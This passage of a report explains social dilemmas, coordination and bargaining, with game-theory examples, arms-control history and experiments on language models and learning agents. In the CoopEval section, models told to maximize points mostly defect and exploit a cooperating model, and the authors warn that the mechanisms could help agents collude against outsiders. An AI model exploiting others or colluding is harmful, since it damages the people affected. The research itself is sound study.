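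Retaliation is harder to target in larger groups. In the public goods game above, the same formula gives (22 − 16) / (22 − 10), which is again 1/2. But three agents who punish the fourth by withholding their contributions also hurt each other. Dawes adds that defectors in large groups are often anonymous and that no single member can do much to influence another's behaviour. In groups of any size, one mistake also ends cooperation for good under grim trigger.

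### Reputation

Agents that keep changing partners can't punish a defector themselves, but the defector's later partners can if they know about the defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe a rule called "standing", in which everyone starts with a good label and an agent gets a bad one if it defects against partners who are all good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, so an agent that cheats good partners loses the benefits of cooperation with later ones.

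The rule requires a lot of information. Suppose agent A cheats B, and C punishes A by defecting. Someone who sees only that C defected might conclude that C is a cheat and punish C. To judge C correctly, they need to know that A was bad, which depends on whether B was good. An agent can also avoid punishment by taking on a new identity, or if the records are unreliable.

### Mediators, contracts and side payments

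A mediator is a program or person that announces a plan in advance and then chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. In the shared-service game, it could promise to pay on behalf of both firms if both delegate, and not to pay on behalf of a firm that delegates alone. If the second firm delegates, the first gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If the second firm doesn't delegate, the mediator doesn't pay on the first firm's behalf, just as the first firm would have chosen itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone.

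The mediator doesn't need to punish anyone or transfer money. But both firms have to give it control of the decision and trust it to follow its plan. Neither firm gains by delegating alone, so both could also keep acting for themselves and not pay.

A contract instead changes the payoffs. Suppose the firms sign an enforceable agreement under which a firm that doesn't pay owes 3 to one that does. A firm that leaves the other to pay now gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by paying too. A firm that pays alone gets 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 it would get by not paying, so paying is now dominant. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because it would exceed both greed (2) and fear (1).

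Contracts need someone to observe what each side did and collect the penalty. Dawes warns that rewards and punishments use up resources, sometimes more than cooperation produces. Each firm gains 2 when both pay, so enforcement that costs each firm more than 2 leaves them worse off than letting the service fail. Tewolde and colleagues add that some things can't be transferred at full value, such as an object that matters only to its owner.

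It also matters that both sides have to accept a contract before it takes effect. Suppose that each firm instead makes its own binding promise to give the other 2.1 for paying. Both then have a reason to pay, and the two side payments cancel out. But the first firm can do better with different promises:

- It offers the second firm 1.1 for paying alone, which makes that slightly better than not paying.
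- It also promises to give the second firm 2.2 if it pays itself. This more than wipes out the 2.1 it would receive for paying, so everyone can see that it won't pay.

The second firm now pays alone, and the first gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that unilateral promises of side payments can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

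### Testing the remedies on language models

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium, given the right conditions. Defecting throughout remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the proof doesn't say what real agents will do. CoopEval tests this with four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
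- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute 1 unit. Contributions grow by half, and the players share the result equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, either can get 6 by cutting to 4, and similar reasoning leads them down to 2.
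- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, but the partner can get 20 by keeping everything, which leaves the investor with 0. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, both get 4.

The last two games aren't social dilemmas in Dawes's strict sense. An investor who expects the partner to share does better by investing, and a seller who expects the other to name 5 does better by naming 4 than by naming 2.

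The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The researchers told each to maximize its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and models could see the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed designs, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning design.

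The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
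| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited its cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. With no mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2, because the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99 or more. Under these mechanisms, selfish users have a reason to choose models that cooperate. When models explained their choices, they mostly appealed to their own payoffs and to equilibrium reasoning, not to trust or the common good. (The simulation only changed how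 common each of the six models was. It didn't allow for new models trained to exploit the mechanisms.)

Reputation worked worst. Giving the models records of earlier partners made them cooperate less, although in theory such records should help agents tell punishment from cheating. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which removes much of the reason to build a good reputation. They cooperated more when another round was less likely, although the future should then matter less to them. They also cooperated more when they could see fewer past rounds, perhaps because they handle long records badly.

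Contracts had the highest average, but the gains were uneven. A contract can secure cooperation and still leave one principal worse off than if everybody had defected. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point when everybody defects. Under contracts, the Qwen model averaged 1.78 points, but Claude averaged only 0.85. Claude's results varied a lot between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

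Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often didn't delegate to the mediator that won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomized to stay unpredictable. But because the models voted on which design to use, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

The benchmark carries out contracts and mediators' plans automatically and without cost, so it leaves out the enforcement problem that Dawes stressed. It also measures cooperation only by the players' own payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, cooperation means two sellers keeping their prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against everyone else.

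### Sharing a limited resource

Other experiments give language models a resource they can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The remaining fish double every month up to that limit, so each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and can talk about it.

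Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested never made the resource last for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Adding a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit reduced this to 33.3%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

Incentives only partly explain these failures, because even a selfish agent that plans ahead has reason to keep the lake stocked. Piatti and colleagues found that the models had trouble working out the long-term effects of their catches. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer.

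Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let eight newer models propose binding laws for a similar fishery. The laws were short computer programs that took effect if a majority approved, and they could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of runs in which the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. With only 40 runs in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

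When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, self-government raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. Restraint alone couldn't save everyone, so the agents had to decide who would bear the loss. They often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. Across all the standard runs, only 1.6% of proposed expulsion laws passed when the preview named the member who would have to leave, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

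Votes also depended on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm asked models to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would only happen in a later crisis. Starting the community with a shared reserve of 100 units worked better than majority rule alone, raising the success rate under scarcity to 27.5%. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve, but they almost stopped proposing expulsions.

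## Borderline games and situations that combine the three

Many real situations, like Rehm's failing fishery, combine a social dilemma with a dispute over who should bear the cost. Even very simple games like the Stag Hunt and Chicken fit more than one definition, and researchers disagree about how to classify them.

### Where the Stag Hunt and Chicken belong

These payoffs fit Chicken, the game between two drivers on a collision course:

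| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has greed (4 > 3) but not fear (0 < 1), and the Stag Hunt has fear but not greed. The table compares both games with the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, each played once.

| Definition | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Bach or Stravinsky |
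|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma, strict (defecting is dominant) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Social dilemma, wide (greed or fear) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordination problem, loose (several equilibria) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination problem, narrow (several Pareto-optimal equilibria) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bargaining problem (agents rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

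Under the wide definition of a social dilemma and the narrow definition of a coordination problem, the Stag Hunt is only a social dilemma. Under the strict definition of a social dilemma and the loose definition of a coordination problem, it is only a coordination problem. Under the strict definition of a social dilemma and the narrow definition of a coordination problem, it is not a social dilemma, a coordination problem or a bargaining problem.

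Fields differ in how they use the term "social dilemma". Machine learning researchers tend to follow the wide definition. For example, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Stag Hunt and Chicken as social dilemmas. Social scientists often treat the Stag Hunt as a coordination problem. Heckathorn (1996) does so in analysing collective action, because people in such a game will take part once they are assured that others will. Some authors use "social dilemma" more loosely still. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) applies it to pairs of foragers that both explore or both stay put when their total payoff would be higher if only one explored. One of the two may do worse in that outcome, whereas both definitions in the table require an outcome that is better for everyone.

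What it would take to fix a game is a better guide to its type than what people usually call it. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a paper for legal scholars, discusses bank runs, which several law articles describe as a classic prisoner's dilemma. But withdrawing money takes some effort, so a depositor who expects everyone else to keep their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. Withdrawing is worthwhile only for a depositor who expects others to withdraw, as in the Stag Hunt.

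This affects what a guarantee can do, because a guarantee removes only the fear of cooperating alone. That fear is the whole problem in the Stag Hunt but only half of it in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt matrix from earlier, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. If a guarantor promised to raise that to 2.5, hunting stag would be better whatever the partner did. Both would then hunt stag, and the guarantor would never have to pay. Deposit insurance relies on the same principle. A similar promise in the shared-service game might raise the payoff for paying alone from 0 to 1.5. Paying alone would then beat the 1 that each firm gets when neither pays, but a firm whose partner pays would still do better by not paying, getting 5 instead of 3. In both of the new pure-strategy equilibria, one firm pays and the other doesn't, so the guarantor has to cover the difference every time.

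Chicken contains two problems. In its two pure-strategy equilibria, exactly one driver swerves. Both equilibria are Pareto-optimal, but each driver prefers the one where the other swerves, so choosing between them is a bargaining problem. In the third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time, so they crash in a quarter of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

A shared coin toss to decide who swerves raises each driver's expected payoff to 2.5. That settles the bargaining problem, but both drivers would do better if both swerved, and each would then be tempted to go straight. A mediator can recover some of the difference by giving private instructions. Suppose the mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. A driver told to swerve doesn't know whether the other will swerve too. Swerving gives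 3 or 1 with equal probability, and going straight gives 4 or 0, so either choice has an expected payoff of 2 and the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so complying gives the higher payoff. On average each driver gets 8/3, or about 2.67. No other scheme of this kind yields a higher total, so gaining the last third of a point per driver requires changing the drivers' incentives, such as through repeated encounters or a penalty.

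In *Inequality in Collective Action Problems*, Holzinger (2012) classes both Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky as "disagreement problems", because players who can talk still have to agree on who gets the better outcome. She also notes that Chicken has an equal Pareto-optimal outcome that isn't an equilibrium, while Bach or Stravinsky has no equal Pareto-optimal outcome without lotteries.

### From a dilemma to a bargaining problem

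Repetition can turn a pure dilemma into a bargaining problem, as it did with the shared service. Suppose two firms share a gateway, a server that passes messages between their agents. In every round, each firm can contribute to the gateway's upkeep. Each contribution gives each firm 2, but contributing costs the first firm 3 and the second firm 3.5, because the second firm's equipment is less suitable.

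| | Second firm contributes | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm contributes** | 1, 0.5 | −1, 2 |
| **First firm does not** | 2, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other firm does, the first firm loses a net 1 by contributing and the second loses a net 1.5, so neither contributes if they play once. This is a social dilemma by either definition. Because it has only one equilibrium, the firms have nothing to bargain over unless a court will enforce a deal.

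If they play repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain cooperation, but they have to decide what each should contribute. The second firm might argue that it should sometimes be excused, since it pays more and gains less. Suppose a shared random signal excuses it in a fraction s of rounds, while the first firm always contributes. Their average payoffs are

first firm: (1 − s) × 1 + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s

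second firm: (1 − s) × 0.5 + s × 2 = 0.5 + 1.5s.

Both firms get more than 0 whenever s is below 1/2. The sum of the payoffs is 1.5 − 0.5s, which is highest when the second firm is never excused. The product is 0.5 + 0.5s − 3s², which is highest at s = 1/12. The payoffs are equal when 1 − 2s = 0.5 + 1.5s, which gives s = 1/7. The last column below shows the minimum common discount factor needed to sustain cooperation if a single breach ends it for good.

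| What the firms maximize or equalize | Rounds excused | First firm | Second firm | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nash product | 1 in 12 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Equal payoffs | 1 in 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also 1 in 7, because each firm could get at most 1.25 from a deal the other would accept. Demir and colleagues suggest another way to compare unequal agents, which is to place each agent's payoff on a scale from its own worst outcome to its best. Equalizing the firms' positions on those scales would excuse the second firm in about 1 round in 11 or 12.

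The firms would lose much more by getting none of these deals than by getting one rather than another. Yet suppose the first firm's agent expects a contribution every round, while the second firm's agent thinks it is entitled to skip one round in seven. The first agent will treat a skipped round as a breach. If both agents then stop contributing forever, cooperation lasts six rounds on average, even though each firm would have preferred the other's deal to none.

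McAdams describes the same danger in trade treaties, drawing on the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast. Two countries agree to cut tariffs, and one then passes a health law that also keeps out imports. If they have different ideas of what counts as cooperating, the other country retaliates against what it sees as cheating, the first sees the retaliation as unprovoked, and the agreement breaks down. McAdams models this as a prisoner's dilemma with two incompatible ways to cooperate. If both countries use the same one, their payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. If they use different ones, each gets 1, no more than if both had defected.

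Patience makes cooperation more secure, but it also gives the firms more possible deals to disagree about. With a discount factor of 0.65, the gateway firms can sustain only deals that excuse the second firm in about 21–23% of rounds. Below that range the second firm has too little reason to contribute, and above it the first firm does. All the principles in the table then lead to the same deal, the one nearest 21%, so the firms' disagreement about fairness no longer matters. The range widens to about 10–29% at a discount factor of 0.7 and to 0–44% at 0.9.

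### Fearon's two stages

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, based a theory of how states cooperate on this interaction. Earlier writers had sorted international problems into types, treating arms control as a prisoner's dilemma, for example, and technical standards as a coordination problem. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. States first have to bargain over which agreement to adopt, since there is almost always more than one way to write a treaty, and then enforce it, since each may gain by cheating.

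In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out, though going without a deal hurts them, until one concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating goes undetected for a while. The deal is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more if cooperation collapses. Between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. The second gateway firm is in that position when it has to contribute every round.

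Surprisingly, states hold out longer in the first stage when they care more about the future. They gain more from winning better terms, because they expect to enjoy them for longer, and they lose less by waiting. Suppose the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, counting no deal as zero, and states discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, the expected delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63%. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the expected delay doubles to two years and that chance drops to 39%.

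Even so, patient states don't waste more of their potential gains than impatient ones. In that equilibrium, each state is always indifferent between conceding and waiting, so its expected payoff is what it would get by conceding at the start, which is the value of its less favoured deal. This holds whatever the discount rate. Greater patience makes the standoff longer but reduces the loss from each year of delay, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

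The result also depends on there being only two deals. In Rubinstein's model, where players can propose any split and know everything relevant about each other, they agree at once however patient they are. Fearon acknowledges this and says that bargaining theory does not settle the question when states have private information. In some equilibria, delay disappears as states become more patient. In others, it grows without limit, because a state with a strong position has to wait longer to prove it.

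Fearon cites trade talks as evidence, since they often stalled over who would make concessions and seldom over how to prevent cheating. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the US and Europe let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

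Such cases can't show that bargaining is the bigger obstacle, Fearon explains, because states that expect cheating to ruin any agreement have no reason to negotiate seriously. A researcher who studies serious negotiations will therefore mostly see cases in which enforcement was manageable. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom add that states may keep their treaties because they promise only what they can enforce. Fearon replies that if fear of cheating were seriously harming governments, we should see them searching for better ways to monitor each other.

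### Too many prisoner's dilemmas?

Researchers had long complained that the prisoner's dilemma crowded out other models. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it a mistake to treat that game as the only collective action problem. He compared the prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game, varying the number of choices, rounds and players and the distribution of power. He found that the two games lead to different conclusions about how institutions form and how stable they are.

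McAdams measured the imbalance in American law journals with a database search in August 2008, which found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and 243 that mentioned the Stag Hunt, Chicken or Battle of the Sexes. He suggests two reasons for the prisoner's dilemma's appeal. The one-shot game has a single equilibrium, so it gives a clear prediction, and solving it benefits everyone, so a law proposed to solve it looks uncontroversial. In games with several equilibria, history and culture can affect what people do even if their payoffs are the same, and a law that selects one equilibrium may favour one group over another.

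The habit can also lead to plain errors. McAdams found a judge and several law professors who told the story of the two prisoners so that both go free if both stay silent. That version is a Stag Hunt, because a suspect who expects the other to stay silent can do no better than to stay silent too and go free.

A count of mentions doesn't show how many articles used the wrong model, though, and a familiar example can be useful. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom McAdams quotes, compared the repeated prisoner's dilemma to *E. coli*, the bacterium that biologists use as a standard laboratory organism. Neither Snidal nor McAdams wanted to abandon the prisoner's dilemma. Snidal presented the coordination model as a complement to it, and McAdams agrees that prisoner's dilemmas are common and that legal sanctions often solve them.

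Fearon's objection applies to the critics too, because arguing about whether coordination or the prisoner's dilemma is more common makes little sense if most situations involve both. Snidal had noticed that a longer future might make states care more about who gets what, but he expected the stability of coordination to matter more in most cases. Fearon thinks the struggle over terms can be the main obstacle to cooperation. He also warns against treating a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of bargaining merely because it has many equilibria. The game contains no offers, counteroffers or concessions, so it can't explain how the players settle on one equilibrium.

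### What the map of two-by-two games settles

Counting the possible games might seem a more objective way to judge which kinds are common. When two players have two actions each, there are four outcomes, which each player can rank in 24 ways without ties. That makes 576 combinations. Swapping the rows or the columns only changes the labels, so dividing by four leaves the 144 games that Dafoe and colleagues mention. Twelve of these look the same to both players. The other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in who is the row player. Counting each pair once gives 78 games in total, the number Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer reached in 1966.

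Holzinger sorted all 78 games by the number of equilibria, whether those equilibria are Pareto-optimal, how much the players' rankings conflict, and whether the good outcomes are equal.

| Type of game | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 22 | Nothing: the only equilibrium is good for both |
| Unequal equilibrium | 29 | The only equilibrium is Pareto-optimal but favours one player |
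| Defection | 4 | The only equilibrium is worse for both than another outcome |
| Coordination | 6 | There are several equilibria, and both players rank the same one first |
| Disagreement | 6 | There are several equilibria, and each player prefers a different one |
| No stable choice | 8 | Some player always wants to switch |
| Pure conflict | 3 | One player's gain is always the other's loss |

The largest problematic group fits none of the three kinds of problem as this report defines them. Holzinger's example is a couple who share a flat. The one who cares more about cleanliness ends up doing all the cleaning. This outcome is an equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both, but the one who cleans may stop in protest and leave them both with a dirty flat.

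McAdams uses an earlier version of these counts to argue that, if payoffs were random, the Stag Hunt, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and their variants would arise nearly three times as often as the prisoner's dilemma and its variants. He admits that real payoffs aren't random, and Holzinger also says that the number of games of a type needn't match how often people face it. The count does show which games are possible, so it is wrong to assume that a failure to cooperate must be a prisoner's dilemma.

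The map is more useful for showing which games are close to each other. Goforth and Robinson arranged the games in a "periodic table", and *Names for Games* (Bruns, 2015) explains that its order comes from swaps in the players' payoffs. In the shared-service game, a fine of 2.5 on a firm that leaves the other to pay would lower the temptation payoff from 5 to 2.5, below the reward of 3, and turn the game into a Stag Hunt. If a failed service instead cost each firm 2 more, the payoffs when neither pays would fall from 1 to −1, and the game would become Chicken.

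Changing only one firm's payoffs may have no effect. If only the first firm faced the fine, it would want to pay as long as the second did. But the second would still do better by not paying, and the first, expecting this, wouldn't pay either. Holzinger counts three such asymmetric dilemmas among the four defection games. She adds that even an enforceable contract may not solve them, because the cooperative outcome ranks higher for one player than for the other and the players may not agree to it.

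Rankings omit the size of the payoffs, however. Raising the value of the stag from 4 to 10 changes neither hunter's ranking, but each then needs much less confidence in the other to hunt stag. Whether taking turns beats mutual cooperation also depends on these sizes. In the gateway game, both firms rank the outcomes as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so it appears on the map as a symmetric game. The whole dispute over how often to excuse the second firm comes from payoff differences that the rankings omit.

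The pure coordination problem with two data formats isn't among the 78 games, because the firms are indifferent between A and B. Holzinger counts 732 games when ties are allowed. No game with two choices can represent offers and counteroffers, a third party, or a player who hides what a deal is worth.

### Diagnosing a real situation

Since a situation can contain several problems, it helps to look for them one at a time:

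1. Is there an outcome that every party prefers to what they would get without cooperating? If not, there is no joint gain to miss.
2. If everyone did their part, would anyone gain by stopping (greed)? Would anyone lose by being the only one to do it (fear)? Fear alone calls for assurance, while greed calls for something that makes cheating less profitable.
3. Given the available monitoring, penalties and future dealings, which agreements would the parties keep?
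4. Do they rank those agreements differently? If they do, they have a bargaining problem. If they are indifferent, they only need a way to match, and if they all prefer the same one, they need confidence that the others will choose it.
5. If they disagree, would swapping their roles leave the same options open? If so, a coin toss or taking turns treats them equally. If not, they may disagree about what equal treatment means.

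Enforcement comes before bargaining in this list, although the parties themselves bargain first, because deals that nobody would keep aren't worth bargaining over.

Fearon's account of American and Soviet arms control illustrates this. It begins with a dispute over the first question, whether the two sides had a shared interest in a deal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If he is right, there was no shared interest. Fearon thinks there was, and that American leaders were holding out for better terms. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up the effort forever and that the United States shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return.

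The second question involved both greed and fear, because a state that secretly kept or built weapons while the other disarmed would have gained an advantage, and a state that disarmed alone would have been in danger.

The answer to the third question changed over time. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected the Americans to use them for spying, so neither side could verify most agreements. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was an exception, since each side could detect the other's tests and resume its own. The two governments signed one in 1963, after years of failing to agree on inspections for a ban on all tests. By then, reconnaissance satellites were also starting to make it possible to count missiles without sending inspectors.

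Once the two sides could verify limits on missiles, the fourth question became the main obstacle. In the talks that led to the 1972 arms treaty, they argued mostly about how many defensive systems each could have and where, which missiles to count, and what the relative levels should be. The fifth question was hard too, because their arsenals were different and a limit that looked equal under one way of counting could look lopsided under another.

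## Tests with separately trained learning agents

If bargaining problems differ from social dilemmas, a training method that produces cooperation in one may fail in the other. Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training agents in separate runs and then pairing them. The separate runs stand in for separate AI developers, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where several of the researchers worked. Earlier researchers had trained agents to negotiate but had not tested them against agents from other runs.

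The experiments used two methods that had already produced cooperation in social dilemmas.

### LOLA

An ordinary learning agent, or "naive learner", treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It changes its policy to raise its own payoff against the partner's current policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents usually learn to defect, because neither has a reason to cooperate with a partner that hasn't yet learned to reciprocate.

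Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA that takes the partner's learning into account. At each update, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts how the partner will change its policy in one ordinary learning step. This depends partly on the agent's own policy.
2. It works out how that change will affect its own payoff.
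3. It adjusts its own policy to raise the payoff it expects after the partner's step.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' payoffs. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted step. The resulting update is

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η are step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure the effect of small changes in each policy. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much the agent gains from changes in the partner's policy with how far it can influence those changes. Rewarding cooperation with cooperation may cost the agent something now, but it teaches the partner to cooperate.

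In 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and the naive learners −1.98. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round, and mutual defection gives each −2.

The basic version of LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters, which a rival developer is unlikely to share. An agent can estimate them from behaviour, but Foerster and colleagues found that this made cooperation less reliable. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents are paired, each makes a false assumption about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt.

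### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In a game with many steps, an agent can't simply copy its partner's last move, because no single move counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes the sum of both payoffs and a selfish policy that maximizes its own.
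2. It starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds the difference to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. The agent then returns to the cooperative policy.

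Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Pairs of tit-for-tat agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for pairs that always cooperated and 2 for pairs of selfish agents. A new agent trained against a tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate.

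The method assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledged that without this assumption, agents would also have to settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains, and left that problem to future work.

Stastny and colleagues extended the method so that the cooperative policy could maximize any welfare function, not just the sum of payoffs. They compared the sum with an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty when one agent has recently earned more than the other. They also made punishment harsher by using a policy that minimizes the partner's payoff.

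### Four environments and one score

| Environment | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game has the same payoffs as the format game above. The agents get 4 and 1 for matching on A, 2 and 2 for matching on B, and nothing for a mismatch. It isn't a social dilemma because neither agent can gain by breaking a match.

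Stastny and colleagues designed the last environment to combine both problems. Two coins appear at a time: a "cooperation coin", which the agents must reach together to collect, and a "disagreement coin", which only the agent of the matching colour can collect. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. Under a welfare function that gives weight to equality, the worse-off agent therefore sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

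Payoffs in different games aren't directly comparable, so Stastny and colleagues used a normalized score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated how far the agents got from the disagreement point d towards the best possible outcome, then kept the highest result:

score = maximum over w of [w(outcome) − w(d)] / [w(best outcome) − w(d)].

In the format game, always matching on A scores 1 because it has the highest sum. Always matching on B has 80% of that sum, but it also scores 1 because it is the best outcome under the inequity-averse function. Agents that match on A half the time and otherwise mismatch score 0.5. The score measures whether agents cooperate by some reasonable standard, but not which of them gets the better deal. It also depends on d, which designers usually leave implicit, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Stastny and colleagues set d to zero for both agents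 in the two bargaining games.

### What happened in cross-play

The early draft of the paper gives the average payoffs per round in the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| Pair of agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same training run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
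| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, same or separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training cost the LOLA agents about half of their payoffs. They did slightly worse than two agents that each tossed their own coin every round, which would average 1.50 and 0.75. (The cross-play figures come from only 40 pairs, so that small difference may be chance.)

The LOLA agents remembered only the previous round. In self-play, most pairs learned to use A every time, to use B every time or to alternate. These outcomes are the best ones under the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash welfare functions, although nobody had given the agents a welfare function. Chance events in training determined which pattern a pair learned, and agents that had learned different patterns often clashed.

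In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated. That game also has many equilibria, some better for one agent than for the other, but it is symmetric, and mutual cooperation is best under all four welfare functions discussed earlier. Separately trained agents therefore have an obvious outcome to aim for.

The LOLA result doesn't show that bargaining is hard because of fairness. Stastny and colleagues expected LOLA to fail in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky too, where a fair coin toss would satisfy both players. Agents trained through self-play fail in much the same way in the lever game, where there is nothing to bargain over.

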